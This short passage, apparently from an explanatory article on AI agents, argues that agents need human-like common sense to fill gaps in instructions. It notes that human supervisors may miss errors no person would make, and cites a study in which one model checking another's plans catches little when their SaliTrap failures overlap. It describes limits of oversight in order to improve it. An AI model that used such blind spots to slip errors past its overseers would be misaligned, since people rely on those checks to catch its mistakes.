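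Human-like common sense matters more when an agent takes instructions from people. People leave out whatever they expect a listener to know, so an agent has to share those expectations or ask. For example, someone who asks for their car to be washed won't add that the car has to be taken to the car wash. People also supervise an agent by watching for mistakes a person might make, so they may miss one that would never occur to them.

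Developers can have another model check each plan before the agent carries it out, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Wu, Xue and colleagues found that the weaker open models failed on mostly the same SaliTrap questions, so one would rarely catch another's error. Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models, no doubt partly because it had fewer.
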